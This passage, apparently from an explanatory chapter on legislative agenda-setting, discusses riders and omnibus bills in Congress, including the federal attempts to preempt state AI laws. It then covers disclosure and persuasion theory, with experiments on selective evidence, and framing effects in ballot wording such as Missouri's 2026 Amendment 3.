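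The House voted 426 to 0 for repeal on 19 November, as the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of November 19, 2025* (2025) confirms. Thune would not bring the repeal bill to a vote in the Senate, and he faced few consequences for ignoring it.

The House then used the Senate's method, voting 427 to 0 on 22 January 2026 to attach the repeal to a package of spending bills that had to pass by 30 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026). Senator Lindsey Graham, who had planned to sue under the clause, held up the package and demanded that Thune remove the repeal. But Punchbowl News pointed out that removing it would have caused trouble for the package in the House. The Senate passed the package by 71 to 29 on 30 January, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Friday, January 30, 2026*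 (2026).

The senators had changed other parts of the package, so the House had to vote again, and funding lapsed for four days. The House approved the new version by 217 to 214 on 3 February, and Trump signed it that afternoon, according to the consultancy TFG (2026). This made the repeal law, as Senator Martin Heinrich's office announced in *Heinrich's Repeal of the 'Arctic Frost' Provision Signed into Law*.

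Both the clause and its repeal were riders. The clause had almost no open support in the House. Every House member who voted supported the repeal, as did several senators from both parties, but it could not get a vote in the Senate. A rider can therefore get an unpopular item past a majority, or a popular item past a leader who is blocking it.

### What veto threats achieve

A US president cannot veto one item and sign the rest, but he can threaten to veto a bill unless Congress removes a rider. Since 1985, presidents have made many of these threats in public documents called Statements of Administration Policy. Kernell's *Veto Rhetoric* describes the threats as counter-offers, because in each one the president proposes a change that would allow him to sign the bill.

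Political scientists had reasons to doubt that such threats would do much. If legislators think the president is bluffing, they can ignore him. If they believe him, they learn exactly how much he will tolerate and can give him just that.

Hassell and Kernell (2016), in *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders*, tested this on 989 riders to annual appropriations bills from 1985 to 2008. They followed each rider through Congress and compared those that had drawn a veto threat with similar ones that had not. Their counts for each Congress add up to about 260 threatened riders, and roughly 85% of these came from the House Appropriations Committee. The number rose from one in 1985–86 to 54 in 2007–08.

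| | No veto threat | Veto threat |
|---|---|---|
| Congress removed the rider before final passage | 18% | 58% |
| The rider stayed in the final bill | 82% | 42% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the riders. Threats had little or no effect in the House. In the Senate, they made a filibuster 14% more likely and removal of the rider 15% more likely. (A filibuster lets a minority of senators block a bill unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate.) The Senate was also 19% more likely to deadlock and leave the bill for negotiators from both chambers to settle, often as part of an omnibus bill.

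Hassell and Kernell conclude that a veto threat works by rallying the president's party. His allies in the Senate learn from it which riders are worth fighting. They can resist while the bill can still be changed and the deadline may be weeks away, whereas the president can only refuse at the end, when a veto might shut down the government.

The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a threat from the president's choice of which riders to threaten. Presidents may threaten riders that already face strong opposition, which would make threats look more effective than they are. They may also threaten the riders that the other party most wants to keep, which would make threats look less effective than they are. About four in ten threatened riders were still in the bills that Congress sent to the president.

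Legislators can also word a rider to get around the rules for spending bills. Senate rules prohibit new legislation in appropriations bills, as Wallner (2018) explains in *How to spot policy riders in appropriations bills*. A common method is the *limitation rider*, which *Congressional Power over Executive Branch* defines as a clause that forbids an agency to spend money on a specific action. To help the mining company in the hospital bill, a legislature could leave the pollution limit in place but forbid the environment agency to spend money enforcing it at that company's mines.

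### Who puts the extra items in

*Hitching a Ride* (Krutz, 2001) describes omnibus bills as a tool of party leaders, who choose what to attach to a nucleus with wide support. Members debate the nucleus and seldom study the attachments, so a measure that has become too controversial to pass alone can still get through. Nearly all the omnibus bills that Krutz identified became law, while most ordinary bills fail. The important decision is therefore what to attach, and leaders make it before the bill reaches the floor.

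Krutz also gives examples of how little members may know about the bills they vote on. Senator John McCain complained that the omnibus budget bill of autumn 1998 was available only the day before the final vote, in pieces scattered around a cloakroom. Asked whether he knew what was in it, Senator Robert Byrd said that only God did. Both parties have made use of this. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Democrats used omnibus bills to pass environmental protections that Republicans opposed, and after 1995 Republicans used them to move policy the other way.

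Hanson's dissertation, *Taming the Senate*, also treats omnibus spending bills as a way for leaders to control the agenda. Such bills are especially useful in the Senate because members are reluctant to filibuster legislation that must pass. Hanson argues that leaders of a united party use them to pursue partisan policies, while leaders of a divided party use them mainly to get the budget passed.

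In a later study, *Just How Unorthodox*, Molly Reynolds and Hanson (2023) found that leaders have less control over the contents than this might suggest. They interviewed ten people, mostly congressional staff, and studied 235 non-spending items that Congress had added to omnibus spending bills between 2007 and 2016. They used plagiarism-detection software to match the items with earlier bills, and found that 94% had already appeared as separate bills.

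Many of the requests came from ordinary members with a local problem. One item, in a 2017 package, rescued a failing health plan for retired coal miners. Another bill helped Louisiana homeowners who lacked clear title because of a nineteenth-century surveying error. Such small public-land bills used to pass easily on their own, until a handful of senators began to filibuster them. Committees then bundled them and looked for a must-pass bill to attach them to.

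The staff said that leaders rarely added anything without approval from the committee responsible for the subject. They also described a "Four Corners" rule, which requires agreement from the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the matter in each chamber, so each of the four has a veto. The four logroll by each naming something they must have, often partisan, and then trading smaller items.

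Sponsorship records partly support this account. In four of the five Congresses studied, the majority party's members sponsored a smaller share of these items than of all new laws. About half of the items had at least one co-sponsor from the other party, but the items were somewhat less bipartisan than public laws overall. On a scale from 0, where all of a bill's co-sponsors belong to one party, to 1, where they are evenly split, the added items averaged 0.32 and all public laws averaged 0.38.

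Reynolds and Hanson deliberately left riders out of their study, and most of their interviewees were insiders with reason to think well of the process, so their findings do not rule out the abuses one would expect from Krutz's account. Their data would probably not have included the phone-records clause, because it was in one of the spending bills and not in a separate measure attached to them. The clause also lacked the full agreement that their interviewees described, since both Senate leaders had approved it but the Speaker of the House had not heard of it.

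### The attempts to freeze state AI laws

Since 2025, some Republicans have tried to use one bill after another to *preempt* state AI laws, meaning to override them with a federal rule. The first attempt was a rider on that year's package of taxes and spending, which Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". The rider would have banned state and local AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1 in July 2025, as Quinlan (2025) recounts in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

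Senate rules let members offer amendments to a budget bill of this kind, so senators could reject the ban and keep everything else. House members could not do this with the phone-records clause four months later. But the margin probably overstates the opposition to the ban, because even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

In November 2025, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republican leaders were trying to put a new version into the NDAA. Trump backed the idea, writing "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Jonathan Walter, a policy adviser at a civil rights group, told Quinlan that nobody could argue the provision had anything to do with defence. This rider also failed when congressional leaders left it out of the final bill that December.

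The NDAA gave the plan's supporters less leverage than a funding bill would have. It sets military policy, but appropriations bills provide the money, so delaying it does not by itself close any government offices. Scalise had also announced the plan before the text was ready, which gave opponents time to organise. Both a shutdown and surprise helped the phone-records clause, but two cases cannot show which mattered more.

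Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he issued an executive order against state AI laws, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

In June 2026, supporters of preemption began to offer something in return. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. The bill would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*) and extend until 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks (GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*).

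Days later, Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that the White House was negotiating with key senators over a larger package that would also block state AI laws for three years. In exchange, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification requirement, and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with AI imitations of people's voices and likenesses. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had sponsored the 2025 amendment that removed the ten-year ban, was leading the drafting.

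This was a proposed logroll, because it offered senators who disliked preemption something they wanted in return. Cutting the freeze from ten years to three also made it easier to accept, much as the shipping tax break had to shrink to fit into the hospital bill. People outside the bargain can still lose from it. State legislators have no vote in Congress, and free-speech groups objected to the deal. The Obernolte–Trahan draft is harder to classify. Most of it concerns AI, so it looks more like a compromise on one subject, though the cybersecurity extension may be a way to win extra votes.

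Earlier in 2026, senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported that September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The exemption has the form of a rider because it changes competition law through a bill on military policy. It might instead resemble the miners' health plan, which had enough support to pass but needed a bill to carry it. Such a provision can still be dropped before the two chambers agree on a final text.

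By mid-September 2026, Congress had almost no chance left to act on AI before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026). The dispute over state AI laws was still going on at the end of November, when the privacy group EPIC, which had contested every federal preemption move since the previous December, was arguing that no president or agency can erase those laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

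## How a true but incomplete description misleads

The president read every clause of the hospital bill before she signed it, and House members had found the phone-records clause by the time they voted. Many approvers know less because they rely on a description written by the proposer, who can leave things out. But if everything in the description has to be true, an approver who asks why something is missing can sometimes work out what was left out.

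### Why silence can give a proposer away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's "persuasion game", a salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He may report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising.

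Suppose a seller offers a used van whose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each unit of quality is worth $1,000 to the buyer, and she will pay up to what she expects the van to be worth. The seller knows the quality and has a mechanic's report that proves it. He can show her the report or withhold it.

If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would learn nothing from silence and would pay the average, $2,500. But a seller with a van of quality 3 or 4 can get more than that by showing the report. Once the buyer realises this, she knows that a silent seller has a van of quality 1 or 2, and she offers less.

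| Sellers who keep quiet | What the buyer pays a silent seller | Who gains by showing the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | $2,500 | 3 and 4 |
| 1 and 2 | $1,500 | 2 |
| 1 | $1,000 | Nobody |

The process stops when only the worst seller is silent, so the buyer knows that his van is the worst. Economists call this *unraveling*. Vague statements don't help the seller either. "The quality is at least 2" is true of three of the four vans, but the buyer will take it to mean exactly 2, because a seller with a better van would have said so.

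The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. If this always worked, approvers' suspicion would be enough to make proposers disclose, and no law would be needed to force them.

### Where the argument breaks down

Milgrom's result assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. Suppose instead that the mechanic charges $600 for the report. The report would raise the price of a quality-2 van by only $500, from $1,500 to $2,000, so its seller keeps quiet, and the buyer can no longer tell his van from the worst one.

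The argument also holds only if better proposals gain more by standing out, and they may not when the approver can only say yes or no. Suppose the price is fixed at $2,400. If all the sellers keep quiet, the buyer expects a van worth $2,500 and says yes. Even the seller with the best van gains nothing by showing the report, since he already has his sale. At a fixed price of $2,600, she would refuse a silent seller, so sellers with vans of quality 3 or 4 would show their reports. An approver inclined to say yes can therefore learn less than one inclined to say no.

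A buyer may also not know whether the seller has any information to withhold. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this idea to explain why managers hold back earnings forecasts that would affect the share price but not the earnings themselves. Suppose half of all van sellers have no report and know no more than the buyer does. Sellers who can prove a quality of 3 or 4 still do so. The rest keep quiet, and the buyer pays them

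(0.5 × 2.5 + 0.125 × 1 + 0.125 × 2) / 0.75 ≈ 2.17

or about $2,170. The seller who knows that his van is worth $1,000 gets more than double that by hiding among sellers who know nothing. They pay for it, since their vans are worth $2,500 on average. If fewer than a third of sellers lack a report, the quality-2 seller does better to show his, but the worst seller can still hide. In the same way, a user who hears nothing about backups can't tell whether an AI agent found one or never looked.

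Even an approver who knows that the proposer is well informed may not know how many facts the proposer had to choose from. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has the lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the customer doesn't know what other comparisons the salesman could have made. Unlike a van buyer who knows which document to request, the furnace customer would have to guess what to ask for.

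Finally, the approver may not be suspicious enough. If the van buyer pays silent sellers $2,200, those with vans of quality 1 and 2 will keep quiet. The average value of their vans is $1,500, so she overpays by $700 on average.

### Three good effects out of ten

Suppose a city's transport office proposes a new bus timetable that has ten separate effects on passengers. Each effect leaves them better off or worse off by 1 unit, and before anyone studies the timetable, the two are equally likely. The office has studied it and found three good effects and seven bad ones, so the timetable would leave passengers worse off by 4 units. The office sends the council a summary that accurately describes the three good effects and omits the seven bad ones.

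The council's estimate depends on what it assumes about the rest.

| What the council assumes | Its estimate of the total effect |
|---|---|
| The timetable has only these three effects | +3 |
| It has ten, and the office picked three at random | +3 |
| It has ten, and the summary had room for only three | +0.4 |
| It has ten, and the office could have listed every good one | −4 |

In the second row, the seven missing effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out on average. In the last row, unraveling works. The council knows the office would have listed a fourth good effect if it had found one, so the council treats all seven missing effects as bad.

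The limit of three protects the office. About 95% of all such timetables have at least three good effects, so a summary listing three rules out very little. Those timetables average 5.2 good effects, which gives an estimated net effect of about +0.4. A council that reasons perfectly would therefore approve this timetable and leave passengers worse off by 4. It would be right on average over many proposals, but about a third of the timetables it approved on this basis would do more harm than good.

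The council could also suspect that the timetable has more effects than the summary lists. Suppose it initially thinks three effects and ten are equally likely. Only one in eight timetables with three effects would have three good ones, while nearly all those with ten would have at least three. After reading the summary, the council should put the chance of ten effects at 88%.

### Experiments on silence and selection

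In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unraveling argument in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely matched how much they withheld, which suggests that they withheld information because they expected to benefit. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out.

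Jin and colleagues say this result holds when receivers do not get repeated feedback. That leaves open whether people learn to distrust omissions once they see what was left out.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students in New York that gives a partial answer. Each pair of players was told that an urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. The urn held balls marked A, B, C or D. If it was red, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and if it was yellow, 10% were As and 45% were Ds. One player, the sender, saw the urn's colour and a random draw of balls, and could show some of those balls to the other player, the receiver. The receiver then stated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the urn was red. Senders earned more when that number was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

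In some sessions the sender drew one ball and could show it or not, much like the seller with his report. Senders showed it 66% of the time, although the theory predicts at least 78%. Receivers who saw nothing gave answers about 10 points too high. In sessions with three balls, all of which the sender could show, receivers who saw none gave answers about 15 points too high. Receivers played 30 rounds and learned after each one what the sender had drawn, and these figures come from the last 15 rounds. The results replicate the excessive optimism that Jin and colleagues found and suggest that feedback did not eliminate it.

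The experiment's main purpose was to compare silence with selection. Earlier experiments, including *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023), had compared evidence that a sender chose with evidence drawn at random. Farina and colleagues instead varied how many balls the sender could choose from. The table covers the sessions in which senders could show up to three balls. The last two columns give correlations with the urn's true colour, where 1 would mean that the receiver always got it right.

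| Balls drawn | Share of the three places senders filled | How far receivers' answers were too high | Correlation if receivers had made the best use of what they saw | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 5 points | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 95% | 5 points | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 97% | 12 points | 0.39 | 0.15 |

When senders had many balls to choose from, they stopped hiding evidence and showed their best balls. Requiring them to show three balls would have changed almost nothing, because nearly all of them already did.

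Surprisingly, senders who picked three balls from ten conveyed slightly more than those who drew only three, as the middle row shows. Ten balls drawn from a red urn have a 90% chance of including at least three As, compared with only 7% for a yellow urn, so a sender with a yellow urn usually has to show some Bs or Cs, which reveals the colour. With 50 draws, even a yellow urn yields three As about 89% of the time, so three As are very weak evidence of the colour. Choosing the best three facts therefore misleads most when good facts are easy to find, as in the 50-ball session and the bus timetable, since nearly any timetable has three good effects.

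Receivers partly understood this. When they saw an A that was the only ball drawn, their average answer was 82, which was correct. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, their average answer was 64. The correct answer would have been about 50 if all senders had shown their best ball. Some did not, so the correct answer was a little higher, but receivers in these sessions were still about 10 points too high on average.

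Receivers' mistakes about selected evidence and about silence were similar in size, but selection caused more error overall because it was much more common. When there were one or three balls to draw from, receivers saw silence or missing balls about a third of the time. When there were 50, they saw selected evidence in nearly every round.

Receivers in this experiment always knew how many balls the sender had drawn. Real approvers often don't know how much information the proposer has, and some may not think to ask, so errors outside the laboratory could be larger. They could also be smaller, because a council can question an official it has dealt with for years, while the students in the experiment faced a new partner each round and could not ask questions.

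People who receive a partial disclosure may not become more suspicious about what was left out. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes of something than when they could disclose only one, because they expected receivers to grow suspicious if they revealed one attribute and hid the other. But receivers did not become more suspicious, and they missed the connection between what the sender had revealed and what he had not.

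### Claims that nobody can check

The van seller could not forge the mechanic's report. If sellers had no reports and could only talk, every seller would say his van was of quality 4. The buyer would learn nothing and pay each of them $2,500. Economists call such claims *cheap talk*, because they cost nothing to make and the listener cannot check them.

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still carry some information if the two sides want similar things. Suppose a council wants to build a flood wall of the right height, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres. Only its engineer knows the right height, and he always wants the wall 1 metre higher. If the council believed his exact figures, he would add a metre. The council would then subtract a metre, and he would add another.

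He can, however, truthfully tell the council whether the right height is above or below 3 metres. The council then builds to the middle of the range he indicates, which is 6.5 metres for "above" and 1.5 metres for "below". If the right height is exactly 3 metres, he wants 4, which is equally far from both. If it is less than 3 metres he prefers the lower wall, and if it is more he prefers the higher one, so he has no reason to lie. An engineer who wanted the wall at least 2.5 metres too high could not tell the council anything it would believe.

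People in cheap-talk experiments tend to be more honest than this theory predicts, and their listeners tend to be too trusting. But in experiments with evidence that can't be faked, senders usually reveal less than predicted. Farina and colleagues think part of this difference comes from how much disclosure the theory predicts. In most disclosure experiments, it predicts that senders will reveal everything, so they can't reveal more than predicted. In the urn experiment, it predicts partial disclosure, and senders often revealed more.

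A minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but held these back when it was yellow and often showed their worst. They seem to have avoided showing the best balls from a yellow urn because it would mislead, even though it would not have been a lie. This cost them money. Among senders who picked three balls from ten, 9% behaved this way and earned about 32 points a round, compared with 60 for those who always showed their best. Such scruples give approvers some protection, but proposers who lack them earn more.

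### Choosing what the approver learns

Besides deciding how much of its information to reveal, a proposer can decide what anyone finds out in the first place. A trade group that drafts a tariff bill, for example, can commission a study of the bill's effects and choose which question the study answers. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) adds this power to the agenda-setter model.

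If the bill fails, the tariff stays at its present level, 0. The trade group wants a tariff of 1. The legislator who must approve the bill does not know which tariff, θ, would be best for her district, and at first neither does the group. The group can commission any study, however detailed or crude, but it cannot distort or hide the result. It can make only one take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

Kim and colleagues assume that her loss from a tariff grows with the square of its distance from θ. She therefore accepts a proposal *p* if

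E[(*p* − θ)²] ≤ E[θ²]

where E means the average over everything she still thinks possible. For a positive *p* this simplifies to *p* ≤ 2E[θ]. It is the same limit as in the agenda-setter model, with her expected ideal in place of her known one.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.8, a deep tariff cut, to 1. Her expected ideal is 0.1, so without a study she accepts at most 0.2. The table compares this with three possible studies. The trade group's loss is the average squared distance of the outcome from 1.

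| What the legislator learns | What the group proposes | Chance the tariff rises | Average outcome | The group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Her exact ideal, which the group does not learn | 0.67 | 37% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Her exact ideal, which the group learns too | Twice her ideal, up to 1 | 56% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Only whether her ideal is above −1/3 | 0.67 | 74% | 0.49 | 0.34 |

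The group does best with the crude study in the last row. If the study's answer is no, she refuses any increase. If it is yes, her ideal could still be anything from −1/3 to 1, with an average of 1/3, so she accepts 0.67. In half the cases where she accepts, she would have refused if she had known her exact ideal. The study's answer is true and she draws the right conclusion from it, but on average she is no better off than under the present tariff.

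Without the crude study, she would accept only 0.2, because a tariff increase might badly hurt her district. Once the study rules out that harm, she will accept much more. In the cases where the increase would badly hurt her district, the group gets nothing from her, but it would have got little without the study anyway.

More detail would not help the group. Suppose a study had two favourable results, one leading her to accept 0.5 and the other 0.8. The group could merge them into one and get a proposal in between every time, with the same average and less risk. Detail about the unfavourable cases would not help either, because the tariff stays at 0 in all of them. With the best study, the group has no use for menus of options, which can help a proposer who is unsure what the approver wants. In this version of the model, it also makes no difference whether the group drafts its bill before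 or after the study.

The dividing line is at −1/3 rather than 0 because the group in this example dislikes risk. With the line at 0, the group could ask for its ideal of 1, but the legislator would refuse 44% of the time. A group that cared only about the average outcome would accept that risk.

Sometimes the proposer does best by providing no information. If the legislator's expected ideal is already 0.5 or more, she accepts a tariff of 1 without a study. The group also does best without a study when both sides certainly want to move in the same direction. Suppose her ideal is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. Without a study, the group proposes 0.6 and she accepts. If a study revealed her ideal, the group would get 0.4 or 0.8, which averages to the same 0.6 but adds risk. A small chance of disagreement may not justify a study either. If her ideal ranges from −0.2 to 1, the group can get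 0.8 for certain, and a study would put that at risk.

The proposer gains most from persuasion when the approver has good reason to fear the proposal. So a commissioned study is a poor guide to whether the proposer expects agreement, since a proposer who expects serious resistance may pay for a study and publish the result in full, while one confident of approval may commission nothing.

These findings depend on the squared loss, under which only her expected ideal matters. If her loss were instead proportional to the distance, the group might gain from a study even when both sides want an increase, and the study could need more than two results. The group might also do better to run the study before drafting the bill. Kim and colleagues leave open what happens if the proposer is an expert from the start, or if the approver knows her own preferences and the proposer does not.

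The group must also be unable to hide or embellish what the study finds. Suppose it privately learned θ and could reveal as much or as little of the truth as it liked. When her ideal was 0.5 or higher, the group would prove this to her and ask for 1 instead of 0.67. She would then infer a lower ideal whenever the group didn't offer this proof, so she would no longer accept 0.67 when told only that her ideal was above −1/3. This is the unraveling argument again, and here it works against the proposer. The group can avoid this problem by fixing its proposal at 0.67 before it learns anything, because it then can't ask for more and has no reason to reveal more.

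## How the wording of a question changes approval

The transport office misled the council by leaving out seven of its ten findings. Framing in the strict sense, which psychologists call *equivalence framing*, uses different words to give the same information, so a reader can work out one description from the other. For example, a reader who is told that the clean-up keeps 95% of the files can work out that it deletes 5% of them.

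Most disputes about official wording concern a looser kind of framing, in which the drafter chooses which true features to stress. This choice also changes what the reader learns. An approver can correct for it if someone supplies the missing fact, but that remedy doesn't work for equivalence framing, which leaves no fact out.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. The students chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. One group read the outcomes as numbers of lives saved, and the other as numbers of deaths.

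| Description | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Both groups faced the same choice, since 400 of the 600 people die if 200 survive. Tversky and Kahneman explained the groups' different preferences by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life matters a little less than the one before. They later estimated, for money, that the felt value of a gain is roughly proportional to its size raised to the power 0.88. If lives work the same way, saving 200 people for certain feels like 106 units and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 feels like 93, so the certain programme looks better.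 When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths feel like −195 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels like −186, so the gamble looks better.

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The effect held up, but it was about half as large as in the original, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 30 percentage points instead of 50.

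Psychologists disagree about whether the two descriptions are equivalent. David Mandel found in 2014 that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. When he wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the effect disappeared. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) found that the effect persisted after similar clarifications. Even in the standard example, some of the effect may come from readers inferring different facts from the two versions.

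### Experiments on ballot wording

The political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan tested the wording of real ballot measures in a 2010 experiment, published in 2015. They asked about 6,100 US adults how they would vote on California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage and on a Colorado measure about public funding for abortion. Each person saw one of two descriptions of each measure, chosen at random. Some also saw endorsements from prominent interest groups.

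*Are Ballot Titles Biased?* (Elmendorf and Spencer, 2013) summarises the results from an earlier draft of the study. The change in wording moved support by eight percentage points on both measures, but the effect was about half as large among people who saw endorsements. The draft also covered a San Diego school bond, where mentioning the rise in property tax needed to repay the bond made no difference to support.

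Both descriptions of the marriage ban were realistic. California's official label began "Eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry", and the alternative came from the petition that the ban's supporters had circulated earlier. A voter could learn from the official label, but not from the petition, that same-sex couples could already marry in California and that a "no" vote would preserve that right. The experiment can't separate the effect of this information from the effect of a harsh word like "eliminates".

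An experiment by Hastings and Cann (2014) with 828 people found a slightly larger effect on the same issue. *Ballot measures* (2022), from The Journalist's Resource, and its companion reviews of research show that a title alone can change many votes. The Journalist's Resource reports that about 39% voted yes under the title "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", compared with just over 50% under "Protect Marriage".

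Ted Rossier (2021) came closer to equivalence framing by describing a tax rise for schools in two ways. Support was 60% among people who read that it would add "one cent per dollar", but only a third among those who read that it was "a 22 percent increase". Both descriptions are correct if the existing tax is about 4.5 cents on the dollar, since 1 / 4.5 ≈ 22%. But a reader who doesn't know the existing rate can't convert one into the other, and may read "22 percent" as a share of what she spends. Rossier recruited his 502 participants online, and they had nothing at stake.

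Plain words seem to help a measure too. Hillary Shulman and colleagues (2022) had 240 registered voters in Ohio vote on obscure measures from other states. They were more likely to vote yes when the text used common words, and more likely to vote no or skip the question when it used jargon. But Lucas (2026), in *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, reports that the election website Ballotpedia found that, among 800 real measures, complex ones were somewhat more likely to pass. The experiment is better evidence about wording, because real measures with complex language may differ in other ways, such as how much opposition they attract.

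### When a campaign supplies the missing facts

An error in Fresno County made it possible to test the effect of wording in a real election. In 2010, courts ordered changes to the descriptions of two California ballot measures, but county officials failed to make them, so Fresno voters read the old wording while the rest of the state read the new. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015), in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, found that the wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, an obscure measure about how the state and local governments share tax revenue. It had no statistically significant effect on the vote on Proposition 23, which would have overturned the state's global-warming law and which both sides campaigned on heavily. Evidence from one county isn't conclusive, but the result is consistent with what Burnett and Kogan found with endorsements.

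Campaign arguments can have larger effects than the ballot text. In experiments by Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz (2021), a short argument against a measure cut support by 9 to 24 percentage points, while arguments in favour changed support much less. A slanted description that favours a measure therefore helps its drafter most when nobody pays for a campaign against it.

Many ballot measures get little attention. Barth, Burnett and Parry surveyed Arkansas voters in the last two weeks before the 2014 and 2016 elections and concluded that only about one in four was aware of even one measure. Even fewer people read the measure itself. In a smaller survey in 2012, Burnett and Kogan put a prominent link to the full text directly under the summary, and only 6% of people clicked on it.

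Voters' confusion does not always favour one side. Elmendorf and Spencer describe research by Michael Binder on seven California measures. Binder asked voters what policy they wanted and compared their answers with how they voted. Voters who said they were confused voted against their own preferences 5 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest. On five of the measures these mistakes roughly cancelled out, but on the other two more of them were yes votes.

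### Missouri's Amendment 3

In November 2024, Missouri voters approved a constitutional right to reproductive freedom. It protected abortion until viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb. The following May, the Republican-controlled legislature voted to put a replacement, Amendment 3, on the ballot. It would repeal the 2024 right and allow abortion only in medical emergencies, for fetal anomalies, and up to twelve weeks in cases of rape or incest.

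Among other changes, Missouri's 2026 Amendment 3 would ban gender transition surgery, hormones and puberty blockers for minors. A state law already banned such treatment until August 2027, according to the encyclopedia entry *2026 Missouri Amendment 3*. Anna Fitz-James, a doctor who sued over the amendment, argued that it joined unrelated subjects, but the courts disagreed.

Fitz-James had more success challenging the wording. The legislature's own summary listed six benefits and never mentioned the right that voters had approved six months earlier. A trial judge rejected it in September 2025. He sent one revision back to the Secretary of State, Denny Hoskins, because it said only that the measure would "amend" the 2024 provision, and he accepted the next. Fitz-James appealed, and in December the Missouri Court of Appeals replaced that version as well (*Anna Fitz-James v. Secretary of State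 Denny Hoskins, et al*, 2025). The table compares the versions, and its final text comes from the Missouri Secretary of State's *2026 Ballot Measures*.

| Subject | Legislature, May 2025 | Hoskins's second revision, October 2025 | Appeals court, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 right | Nothing | "Repeal Article I, section 36, approved in 2024" (fourth item) | Repeal of "reproductive healthcare rights, including abortion through fetal viability" (first item) |
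| Abortions still legal | Emergencies, fetal anomalies, rape and incest | Same | Same, plus the twelve-week limit |
| Regulation of abortion | "Ensure women's safety during abortions" | Same | "Allow legislation regulating abortion" |
| Miscarriages and emergencies | "Guarantee access to care" | "Guarantee women's medical care" | Nothing |
| Minors | "Protect children from gender transition" | "Prohibit sex-change procedures for children" | "Prohibit gender transition procedures for minors" |

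Some of these changes replaced loaded words with plainer ones. The most important change correctly told voters what would happen if the measure failed. Hoskins had also written, in a longer explanation for polling places, that a "no" vote "will not amend the Missouri Constitution to allow abortion" in emergencies or after rape or incest. This was literally true, because those abortions were already legal, but a reader could easily have concluded that they were not.

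Suppose a voter places abortion policy on a line from 0, where all abortions are illegal, to 1, where all are legal. Her ideal is 0.6, Amendment 3 is at 0.2 and the existing 2024 right is at 0.8. She should vote no, because the existing right is closer to her ideal. But if the explanation makes her think that rejecting the amendment would leave the law at 0, she votes yes. Some Oregon voters accepted larger school budgets because of the same kind of error.

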